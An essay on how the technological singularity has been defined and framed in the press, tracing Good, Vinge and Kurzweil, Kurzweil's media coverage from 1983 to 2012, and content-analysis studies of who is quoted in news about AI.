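# How the technological singularity is framed in public, and who shapes the framing

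## What the singularity means, and how a news frame works

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, outpaces people's ability to predict or control it. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the idea to general readers in 1983. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted dates for it, and in 2026 several technology executives said that it had arrived. Scientists, companies and journalists have argued about it for much of that time, often without agreeing on what the word means.

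The word comes from mathematics. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, a singularity is a point where an equation's graph heads towards infinity and the equation stops giving meaningful results. The equations for the centre of a black hole behave this way. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the term to technology. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a colleague of von Neumann's who recalled a conversation with him about ever faster progress, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds.

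### Three meanings of one word

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good never called this idea a singularity. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

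Good wrote about the machine with both hope and dread. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. In a 1959 report, which Stafforini excerpts in a collection of quotations, Good had already written that the explosion might end in utopia or in extermination. Good (1962) wanted there to eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

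Vinge described the singularity as a horizon beyond which he thought nobody could forecast. His 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces, compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The column was partly a novelist's complaint that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for its world to be intelligible. In the 1993 paper, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come about in several ways, including through computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He disagreed with Good about docility, writing that a machine more intelligent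 than people would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

In Kurzweil's version of the singularity, each technological advance speeds up the next, so progress follows a smooth exponential curve, and anyone can extend that curve to predict when machines will cross a given threshold. In 2005 he predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2029 and the singularity for 2045.

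An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. A quantity that doubles every two years is finite at every date, and its curve has the same shape everywhere, so someone has to choose which point to call the singularity. A mathematical singularity requires doubling times that keep getting shorter. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Kurzweil's curve cannot grow this way, but Good's loop could, at least until it reached physical limits.

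Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted these ideas into three schools: Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Their modest core claims are that change is speeding up, that smarter minds would make the future very strange, and that intelligence able to improve intelligence would create a feedback loop. These claims support one another, but each school also makes a stronger claim, and the stronger claims conflict. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines claims to know what Vinge says nobody can know. That person also assumes that progress will keep its old pace, even though the engineers would by then be machines that think at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky does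 not spell out the conflict between Vinge and Good, but Good's prediction that the loop will run all the way to superintelligence is about the part of the future that Vinge called unpredictable.

Yudkowsky advocated one school, though his logic does not depend on that. He was also more exact than Good about what an explosion requires. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all and the process dies out. If the average is above 1, the process grows. Good's definition does not settle which side of 1 a real machine would fall on, and much of the technical dispute is about that question.

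Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the different schools of thought on the singularity into "Singularity paste", and that readers of second-hand press accounts came away with a fourth meaning, in which some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge event. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, also blurred the schools by saying that later authors, including Vinge and Kurzweil, had called Good's intelligence explosion the singularity. In April 2011 the *New Yorker*, in a line recorded by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind, if not stronger, although Kurzweil himself expects AI to match humans sixteen years before the singularity.

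Three related terms cause similar confusion. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in almost every field. These two terms describe levels of ability, while recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides that process into three loops: better software, better chip technology, and more chip production. AI would probably take over the software loop first, since the main delay there is the time needed to train a new model, and chip production last, since new factories take far longer to build. A company could therefore reach AGI and see no intelligence explosion, or only a brief one in software that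 stalls for lack of chips.

Each of these meanings calls for different evidence. Someone who announces Good's singularity should be able to show that machines are designing better machines at an increasing rate. For Kurzweil's meaning, a measured trend and a threshold would be enough. Vinge's meaning is the hardest to test, because informed people also fail to predict things in ordinary times.

### How a frame works

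Scholars of communication call the choice of what to stress in a story a frame. Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes one reading of events. A full frame has four parts: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though many stories contain only some of them. Entman's example is American reporting on foreign affairs during the Cold War. The problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

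Entman's best evidence that wording alone can change people's choices comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would certainly save 200 people and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same option was described as one in which 400 people die, 22 percent chose it. Answering a single question in an experiment is very different from reading a newspaper, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it.

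Omission shapes a frame as much as emphasis does. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and almost none argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Reporters covered that debate, so negotiation got little publicity and won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up. On a smaller scale, a page of Good's sayings at organism.earth quotes his famous passage only as far as "the last invention that man need ever make". It leaves out his condition that the machine be docile, so a conditional warning reads as a promise.

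A single word can also convey a frame. Entman notes that once a term is in general use, speakers who avoid it risk losing credibility or confusing their audience. People who doubt that there will be a singularity still have to use the word when they argue about it.

Journalists also need a reason to run a story today, such as a launch, a report or a court ruling, which they call a news peg. For most of the singularity's history there was no event to report, so the pegs have come from people who chose to publish something, such as a book, an open letter or a forecast. Whoever provides the peg is often also the first source the journalist quotes or relies on, and so gets the first chance to say what the problem is. Quoting a sceptical professor later in the story may not change that framing much. Entman distinguished between scattering a few contrary facts through a story and giving a rival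 frame equal prominence, and he thought that the usual rules of objectivity mostly led journalists to do the first.

### One sentence, four stories

If the head of an AI company said, "Machines will surpass us by 2030," four reporters could quote it accurately and write four different stories.

| Story | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Firms that wait will fall behind | Rapid progress in the laboratories | Progress is good and delay is foolish | Buy the tools, or invest in the maker |
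| Safety | People may lose control of the machines | Companies race to build what they cannot reliably control | It is reckless to gamble with everyone's lives | Outside testing, licences or a pause |
| Labour | Machines will take the work that people live on | Employers want to cut their wage bills | Workers bear the cost while owners keep the gain | Bargaining rights, retraining, a tax on the gains |
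| Corporate power | A few firms will decide how everyone uses the machines | Those firms hold the chips, the data and the money | Nobody elected them | Competition law, liability, public ownership |

The pegs and sources would differ too. A reporter covering a product launch would naturally quote the chief executive and a satisfied customer, while one covering a researcher's resignation would quote the researcher. The labour story might be pegged to a round of layoffs and quote a union official and an economist. A story about a merger would quote a competition lawyer.

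None of the four reporters asks what "surpass" means, at which tasks, or how the speaker knows. Their stories depend on the forecast to different degrees. If it is false, the safety story loses most of its urgency, at least for 2030, and the product story loses its sales pitch. The other two are less affected, because employers can cut staff using machines that don't surpass people, and a few firms can dominate a market even if their software is mediocre. A fifth reporter might present the forecast as the problem, name the speaker's need for investors as the cause, call the forecast misleading, and recommend that readers ask for evidence. That is also a frame and has its own omissions, since a writer who explains a forecast by the forecaster's interests can easily forget to check whether it is correct.

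### Why people make promises about technology

Sociologists who study expectations offer a reason why people make such forecasts in public. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) proposes studying the future as something people use in the present "to marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty", rather than trying to predict it. A laboratory with no product yet has little besides forecasts to show investors, recruits and governments. Brown and Michael studied the transplanting of animal organs into people, so their account applies to AI by analogy. They also argue that innovators need to inflate the promise of a field, and that inflated promises can later ruin reputations and investments.

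In what the sociologist Harro van Lente named the promise-requirement cycle, a field gains time and money by making a promise, and its backers later require a result. Audétat (2022) explains in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that the result can fall well short of the promise, as long as it is convincing enough to secure another round of funding.

The strongest evidence he cites is Ulrike Felt's comparison of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors in the late 1980s. These materials carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. The physics was the same everywhere. Newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria, where researchers saw little need to win over a wider public, concentrated on technical detail. Newspapers in the United States, where universities relied on public support and the press worried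 about Japanese competition, ran stories of technological dreams. Felt found that scientists in the field were under severe financial pressure and hoped that visibility would help them compete for funds. The comparison covers only four countries and one branch of physics, but it suggests that exaggeration can begin with scientists as well as reporters.

Audétat argues that frightening promises also sway backers, because a promise gains force from its popularity, whether people are enthusiastic or worried. His main case is a 2013 study in which two Oxford economists ran 702 occupations through an algorithm and estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation. Headlines presented the risk as a certainty and dated it to 2034. The media almost ignored a 2014 Pew Research Center report in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses, and he thinks this was because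 it lacked a striking figure. He also says that big technology corporations are the main producers of such promises, but his example fits that claim poorly because the number came from a university. He describes how the story spread but doesn't count any articles. A promise that brings in money can still turn out to be partly right, yet he treated general artificial intelligence as a tale with little connection to computer science in an essay he submitted a month before the release of ChatGPT.

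### Three questions for every case

Any public claim about the singularity invites three questions: who made it, who carried it, and who gained?

Asking who made a claim about the singularity also means asking which of the three meanings they had in mind and whether outsiders could check their evidence. A forecaster who publishes a method may use the same words as a company that cites its own unreleased system, even though outsiders can't examine that system.

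The carriers are the newsrooms and the people who provided the news peg, arranged the interview or paid for the reporter's time. These groups are less separate than readers may suppose. Audétat recalls that Dorothy Nelkin, who studied science reporting in the 1980s, observed that science journalists and public relations staff have much the same skills and move between the two trades.

Gain can mean sales and investment, but also donations, recruits, influence over a law, or attention. Of the three, it is the easiest to insinuate and the hardest to prove. A contract or grant record shows that money changed hands, but a shared interest shows only that someone had a reason to welcome a claim, and people with such a reason may still be sincere or correct. Critics of the AI companies also gain readers, jobs and funding from their claims, so the same question applies to them.

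## How Ray Kurzweil brought the singularity to the general press, 1983 to 2012

For almost twenty years, the singularity was known mainly to science fiction readers and people who worked with computers. Vinge introduced it in January 1983 in a guest column in *Omni*, a glossy magazine that mixed science with fiction. In his bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". It was an opinion piece, so readers met the idea without hearing from a sceptic.

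Vinge's 1993 paper spread online, and journalists came to him. *Wired* interviewed him in 1995 under a headline that described him as a "Sci-fi Master/Math Nerd" who thought machines were about to rule people as people had ruled the animals. Elon University preserves the headline in its record of early predictions about the internet. Vinge did compare the change to the rise of humans among the animals, but the headline left out his uncertainty. He also told the magazine that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

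In a later reprint of his essay, Vinge predicted that "the general critics of machine sapience will have good press" for a while, but by 2011 Kurzweil was getting the most favourable coverage.

### Joy's alarm and Kurzweil's book

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* provoked a famous reply from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of the book before it came out. In April 2000 *Wired* published Joy's long essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy took much of Kurzweil's forecast seriously and was alarmed by it. Genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) worried him more than nuclear weapons did, because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He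 proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

Joy's essay has all four parts of Entman's full frame, including a remedy that would have cost his own industry a great deal. Its argument also depended on Kurzweil's forecasts being roughly right, so readers who found them absurd had little reason to share Joy's alarm.

Kurzweil's two famous dates, 2029 and 2045, both appear in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). According to Time (2011), he plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy and found that it doubled every couple of years, on a curve that stayed smooth when he extended it back through vacuum tubes and relays to 1900. Such a trend soon produces enormous numbers, since thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion. But a date for human-level intelligence also depends on an estimate of how much computing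 a brain does and on the assumption that somebody will work out the software, neither of which follows from the price of computing.

The subtitle of Kurzweil's 2005 book was *When Humans Transcend Biology*. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 magazine feature, calls it triumphalist and contrasts Kurzweil's excitement with Vinge's deep ambivalence. Kurzweil had linked machines with living forever before any magazine cover did. The book's list of his earlier works includes *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, which he wrote with a doctor.

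Some readers who rejected Kurzweil's timetable liked his goals. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he would probably hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to free the world from loneliness, disease and death.

### A conference gives reporters something to cover

The Singularity Summit gave journalists a regular occasion to write about the singularity. Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, ran it every year from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil co-founded the conference, and the investor Peter Thiel advised the institute.

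Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the fourth Singularity Summit, where tickets cost $498. Two hedge fund managers said they had flown in from London for the weekend because the singularity was vital to their long-term investments. A National Review writer attended a Summit with an audience of about 800 and estimated that more than 95 percent were male. He rated himself 4 before the event and 6 after it, on his own scale from 0 (utter incredulity) to 10 (unquestioning faith). The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* described the scientists and futurists, "bankrolled by the Silicon Valley dollar", at a reception with an open bar in San Francisco in 2010.

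The organisers also invited doubters, and some reporters tested the claims they heard there. Zimmer's *Can You Live Forever?*, which began as an article for *Playboy*, compared the predictions of speakers at the 2009 Summit with the views of more sceptical scientists. Michael Shermer's *In the Year 9595*, published in Scientific American after the 2011 Summit, described how he had asked David Ferrucci of IBM whether Watson, the company's quiz-playing computer, knew that it had won *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci replied that it did, "Because I told it that it won".

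The institute's own concern was that advanced AI should be friendly to people, but a reporter at the 2010 Summit could easily have missed this. The programme included nanotechnology, emergency medicine and the intelligence of grey parrots, and life extension was the most popular topic of conversation after AI. It is also easier to interest an editor in a promise that readers might never die than in a research problem about machine goals.

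### The New York Times goes to Singularity University

In 2009, Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who ran a foundation that awards prizes for inventions, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited school for executives and would-be entrepreneurs. The *New York Times* ran a long feature on the singularity in June 2010, which the reporter Ashlee Vance built around a visit to the school.

Vance's *Merely Human?* opens with Google co-founder Sergey Brin steering a robot with his face on its screen around a class of about 40. The school occupied Building 20 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Mountain View, California, on a site where Google also planned to build. Its nine-day executive course cost $15,000 and its ten-week graduate course $25,000.

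More than half of the about twenty people Vance quotes had founded the school, taught there, paid to attend or given it money, or were Kurzweil's relatives or business partners. Three are outright critics. The British journalist Andrew Orlowski, quoted early, calls the singularity "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship". The other two appear late in the piece. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who designed weapons for the US Navy, had counted inventions per head of world population and concluded that innovation peaked in 1873. William Bainbridge, who evaluated grant proposals for the National Science Foundation, said that exponential gains in computing were not producing exponential results elsewhere. The last person quoted is Kurzweil's son, who says people now see his father as "Much less weird".

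The dominant frames are religion and money. Vance describes a "quasi-religious answer to the Fountain of Youth", but says that most of the executives cared less about living forever than about their next investment. He spends only a few sentences on danger and does not mention the Singularity Institute. James Hughes, who ran a think tank on the ethics of new technology, told Vance that plenty of people thought Kurzweil had "hijacked the Singularity term". Vance himself judged that anyone who came across the term in business was most likely to find Kurzweil's version of it.

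Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* took the feature as a sign of acceptance. John Horgan, a science journalist who had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, considered it a failure of journalism. He called it an "enormous puff piece" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* and objected that the beliefs of rich, clever people are not evidence. He was partly unfair, since he mentioned only one of the three critics. But he had a point about that critic, Huebner, whom he thought "as kooky as Kurzweil", because an eccentric opponent can make Kurzweil look reasonable.

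### Time puts immortality on the cover

*Time* followed with the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on its issue of 21 February 2011. According to Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?*, the line ran on every edition worldwide. Big Think called it the most mainstream endorsement of the singularity so far. Fourteen months earlier, the men's magazine *GQ* had said on its cover that things were about to get "Really Freaky".

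The cover line does not match the story inside. Lev Grossman's story reports Kurzweil's estimate that the artificial intelligence created in 2045 will be about a billion times all the human intelligence that existed at the time of writing. Grossman gives no date for immortality, and Vance had reported that Kurzweil expected people to back up their brains by the 2030s. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* soon reduced the profile to five predictions and gave the date a third meaning, under a warning that the human species might be obsolete by 2045.

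Time's story quotes Kurzweil in seven passages and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who wants to cure ageing, in one. It also includes a line of praise for Kurzweil from Bill Gates. The only named critic is the biologist Dennis Bray, who argued that a cell can take on so many chemical states that binary circuits look crude by comparison. Grossman took Bray's words from a talk at the Summit, which Kurzweil had helped to found. The objection appears about two thirds of the way through the story, after a sentence about the "lot of people" who think the singularity is nonsense, and Kurzweil's reply follows it.

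Grossman does mention danger, saying that the machines might annihilate humanity and that introducing a superior life-form into one's own habitat is a basic Darwinian error. Kurzweil replies that a ban on the technology would require a totalitarian system and would drive research underground. He is answering Joy's argument, which readers never see because the article doesn't mention Joy. Grossman also quotes Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine but ends the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile.

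*Time*'s article gives Vinge one sentence for applying the word "singularity" to Good's idea in the 1980s, and it uses the same 1993 quotation that Vance had used. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge had told a conference in July 2010 that he stood by his window of 2005 to 2030. He described the singularity as the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome", which is much more guarded than *Time*'s cover.

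Grossman insisted that the singularity was "not a fringe idea" but a serious hypothesis, and he cited the large sums people were spending to understand it. His example was Singularity University, with NASA as its host and Google as a founding sponsor. The spending shows that some wealthy people found the idea interesting, but it is little evidence that they were right. Admiring coverage of this kind also helps a school attract customers.

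### Allen's rebuttal and Kurzweil's answer

In October 2011 MIT's *Technology Review* finally gave the sceptics an article to themselves, "The Singularity Isn't Near", by Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft and founder of an institute for brain science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Even then, the occasion came from Kurzweil's side. The title was a play on that of his book, and Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* linked the article to the Summit opening in New York that week.

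According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because neuroscientists have only begun to understand it. Allen and Greaves thought the other two routes were also unlikely to succeed in time. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they allowed that a singularity "might one day occur", though only after a very long time.

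Kurzweil replied in the same magazine about a week later with *Kurzweil Responds* (Kurzweil, 2011). He began by saying that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil had a standing argument that the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain looks, because the genome contains that design and is only about 50 million bytes when compressed. Scientific American had quoted this argument the year before.

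That argument limits the length of the genome's instructions, but not the difficulty of following them. A short program can produce behaviour that nobody can work out except by running it, and a genome needs a cell, a body and years of experience to produce an adult mind. Kurzweil also answered that critics underestimate exponential growth. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than he assumed, ten more doublings would close the gap, delaying his date by twenty years at one doubling every two years. This reasoning works for quantities that do double, such as computing power per dollar. Allen objected that scientific understanding doesn't grow this way, and Kurzweil's price curves can't show whether it does.

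Kurzweil and Allen both gave the brain a central place in the argument. The chatbots that revived the debate in the 2020s learned mostly from large amounts of text, and their makers didn't need a detailed account of the brain. Allen was right that neuroscience would be slow, but its pace mattered less to progress in AI than he thought.

### What Google paid for

Google is the company that recurs in this coverage. Vance reports that Google co-founder Larry Page helped set up Singularity University in 2008, that Google gave more than $250,000, and that several of its earliest employees gave $100,000 each. The software company Autodesk and the investment firm ePlanet Ventures also backed the university.

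These sums are small compared with the fees. One executive course with 30 people paying $15,000 each would bring in $450,000, more than Vance says Google gave. Eighty graduate students at $25,000 each would bring in $2 million, if all paid in full. Google's name was probably worth more to the school than its money. Robin Tedder, a Scottish baron who took the executive course, told Vance that he had "looked at the people involved and thought it was the real deal".

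Kurzweil published his forecast dates of 2029 and 2045 in 2005, years before Google gave the school anything, so the timing does not support the idea that Google paid for the forecast. He and Page later wrote a renewable-energy plan for the National Academy of Engineering, and in December 2012 Google hired him as a director of engineering. The Summits and the magazine covers came before he was hired. The job let writers introduce him as a senior engineer at Google instead of as an inventor who sold supplements.

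Kurzweil stood to gain from keeping the subject in the news. He gave about 60 public lectures a year, had two films to promote and sold health products under the name Ray & Terry's. Horgan had found him "all too sincere" when they debated in 2008, but later wondered whether Kurzweil still believed what he said or was only "spouting it" to sell things.

### Can a misleading story start a useful debate?

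In *Life, but not as we know it*, the media scholar Luke Goode (2018) offers a more generous way to judge this coverage. He accepts that much popular writing on AI is sensational and misleading, but argues that facts alone rarely draw people into a debate about something so technical and so far in the future. "Evocative stories" do, and he thinks the singularity is one. He calls it a myth, in the sense that people retell it because it speaks to their hopes and fears.

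Goode complains that the myth groups everyone together as "humans", so nobody asks which humans will benefit, or who will own or oversee the machines. He also thinks it makes the future sound settled. He cites a 2010 television documentary in which the physicist Michio Kaku wrongly said that most experts agreed the singularity was inevitable. Goode wants writers to "re-gear" the story to raise the questions it now leaves out.

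The two big features support his claim about whose voices dominate. Vance quotes one woman among about twenty people, and Grossman quotes none. The questions they raise are less one-sided. Vance writes about a future split between Haves and Have-Nots, and Orlowski's lifeboat is about class. Grossman asks "Who decides who gets to be immortal?" in a paragraph made up almost entirely of questions, then moves on without asking anyone to answer them. The evocative story got the subject into print in both cases, but only Vance explored it in much depth, because he also reported who was paying.

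Goode claims that singularity stories bring the public into the debate, and Joy's essay supports this better than anything Goode cites. Goode writes that none of the prominent people then warning about AI, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, suggested that anyone could simply halt it. In 2000, after reading Kurzweil, Joy had proposed halting part of the research. So a singularity story can lead a reader to ask whether research should go ahead at all. But Joy was a chief scientist with access to *Wired*, and Goode has no data on ordinary readers, so Goode's claim remains a plausible guess.

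Goode points out that the singularity competes with other problems for attention. In his example, from the *Guardian* of 21 February 2011, the date on *Time*'s cover, Kurzweil said there was "plenty of time" to deal with climate change because solar power was also on an exponential curve.

### What became of the school and the dates

At the end of 2012 Singularity University, a school that sold courses on the singularity, took over the Summit. A few weeks later the Singularity Institute, the group most worried about the singularity, dropped the word from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

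Google later reduced its support for the school. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in February 2018 that the school had lost its Google funding. The chief executive, Nail (2018), replied in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* that Google had only reduced its support for the main student programme, which the school had already decided to suspend and rebuild, and that it was still backing another project. He also said that Google might reconsider its commitment once the programme reopened, which suggests that little of that grant was left. In November 2019 Bloomberg reported that Nail was leaving and that about 60 people would lose their jobs. Many of them heard the news at a company summit in Athens. By then the school was a for-profit company and had faced allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. Nail had said in 2018 that outside audits repeatedly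 found its employment practices compliant.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, as he had nineteen years earlier in *The Singularity Is Near*. At least one milestone on the way has slipped. In 2011, *Time* reported that he expected scientists to have reverse-engineered the human brain by the mid-2020s, and they have not done so. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has bet him $10,000 that no computer will pass for human before 2030.

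## Who is quoted in news about AI: what the studies have counted

To learn how the press usually writes about AI, which two famous features about Kurzweil can't show, researchers use content analysis. They collect many articles, code each one by fixed rules and count the results. The findings depend heavily on the rules. One team records what prompted a story, another who speaks in it, and another whether it sounds hopeful. Much of the dispute over whether the press hypes AI comes from treating these as the same measurement.

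### Industry supplies the occasion

The claim that companies lead the debate comes from Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. They analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets, combining counts with closer reading. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were pegged to an industry product, announcement or initiative. Of the unique sources, 33 percent came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was almost twice academia's share and six times the government's.

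Industry was the largest group of sources but well short of a majority. The figure for news pegs is more lopsided and probably more important, since whoever provides the peg usually gets the first say.

The Reuters Institute's news release for the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, states that a third of the articles relied on industry sources. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that a third of the sources came from industry, which is a different claim. If each of a hundred articles quoted one executive, one professor and one patient, a third of the sources would come from industry, but every article would quote an industry source. Nielsen's version is more reliable because he co-authored the study.

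The news pegs listed in the release ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation, and only the last comes close to Kurzweil's singularity. Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best way to solve the problem at hand. Brennen cited cuts in specialist science and technology reporting as part of the background. That is plausible, since a newsroom with nobody who can assess a claim may simply report that someone made it, but a count of articles can't test the idea.

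In *What to expect when you're expecting robots* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2022), a study of British coverage, the same three researchers argue that news outlets construct a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that can supposedly solve nearly any problem. Real AGI would be a single system, but the pseudo kind is only an impression left by many stories. One article has AI tackling cancer, another has it improving renewable energy, and a third has it delivering coffee. These products come from different firms and may share little besides a label, but a reader who sees them all called "AI" can easily take them for one thing that does all of it. The researchers attribute this effect to journalists' choice of sources and use of comparisons. David Reid, a professor of AI whom Nielsen quotes, made much the same complaint to the BBC, saying that the media wrongly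 think of AI "as a single entity".

Those articles can make the singularity more believable without mentioning it, because someone who already believes in one all-purpose AI can more easily believe in one that also designs its successor. But the researchers studied the texts using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language builds up assumptions, which doesn't involve asking readers what they concluded.

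Research from elsewhere has produced partly similar results. Nielsen cites a Canadian team who found that news outlets covered AI more as business than as science, and that "very few critical voices" were heard in the established media. He also cites a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who found mostly positive evaluations and an economic slant. But when Weili Wang and colleagues compared Britain, China and India, they found that each country's debate reflected national priorities and fears, so companies are not the only influence. Nielsen had contributed to the literature he was summarizing, and most of it predates the chatbot boom. Many people in the industry would dispute his summary. He reports that several technologists complained in private about relentlessly negative stories on "killer robots".

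### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covered a much longer period and included the singularity as a separate item on its coding sheet. Fast and Horvitz collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to the spring of 2016, more than 3 million, and extracted about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read each paragraph for 15 cents a task. They rated its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list it expressed.

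The list included the hope that a singularity would benefit humanity, for example through immortality, and the concern that it would harm humanity, for example by replacing or killing people. *Time*'s cover and Joy's essay fit these categories quite well. A paragraph about Vinge's idea that nobody can foresee what comes after machines outthink people fits neither category.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI rose sharply after 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, although Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of that fear in the whole period. Their abstract highlights trends in control, ethics, work, health care and education, but doesn't include the singularity among them.

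Counts of such rare themes need care. Fast and Horvitz assigned a hope or concern to a paragraph if at least one of three workers ticked it. They had tested this rule on military uses of AI by checking every ticked paragraph themselves. Requiring two ticks removed all the false labels but lost 41 percent of the genuine ones. Requiring one tick kept all the genuine labels, which was guaranteed because they checked only paragraphs with at least one tick, but about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

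That tradeoff is reasonable for a common theme but may be a bad one for a rare theme. Suppose each worker ticks a given box by mistake once in every hundred paragraphs. Three workers each reading 8,000 paragraphs would then produce about 240 false labels, more than all the mentions of losing control. Workers may have made fewer mistakes with an unusual word like "singularity", but a check on military uses can't show whether they did. The filter can also miss relevant paragraphs. For example, it would exclude a paragraph about living forever in Vance's 2010 feature if that paragraph contained none of the three search terms.

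Horvitz worked for Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in how people see AI, and he and Fast warn in their paper that public concern can lead to regulation "with potentially serious repercussions". His own views were unlikely to affect the scores for tone, because paid strangers did the rating, though he and Fast drew up the list of hopes and concerns. In trying to explain the surge after 2009, they mention advances in machine learning and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had co-written the report on that meeting, so he may have helped to start the wave of coverage he was measuring.

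### Sorting articles by software

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to group 3,098 articles on AI from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and the technology site Gizmodo, published between January 2010 and May 2021. The program gave most weight to words that were frequent in one article and uncommon in the others, then grouped articles with similar words. Nguyen and Hekman settled on 14 groups and named each after looking at its ten most typical words. To check the results, two people coded 210 randomly chosen articles by hand, and they agreed with the software about the main frame in 90 percent of cases.

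The largest group was "Robots in Culture", with 691 articles, and research came second with 564. Automated products and services had 298, and business and finance had 236. These outlets look less commercial than the British ones in the 2018 study, but the results are hard to compare. A group of articles that share words is closer to a topic than to a frame in Entman's sense. Words like "chess", "match" and "player" show that a story is about games, but not whom the writer blames or what the writer recommends. An article in the research group could also have started with a company's announcement.

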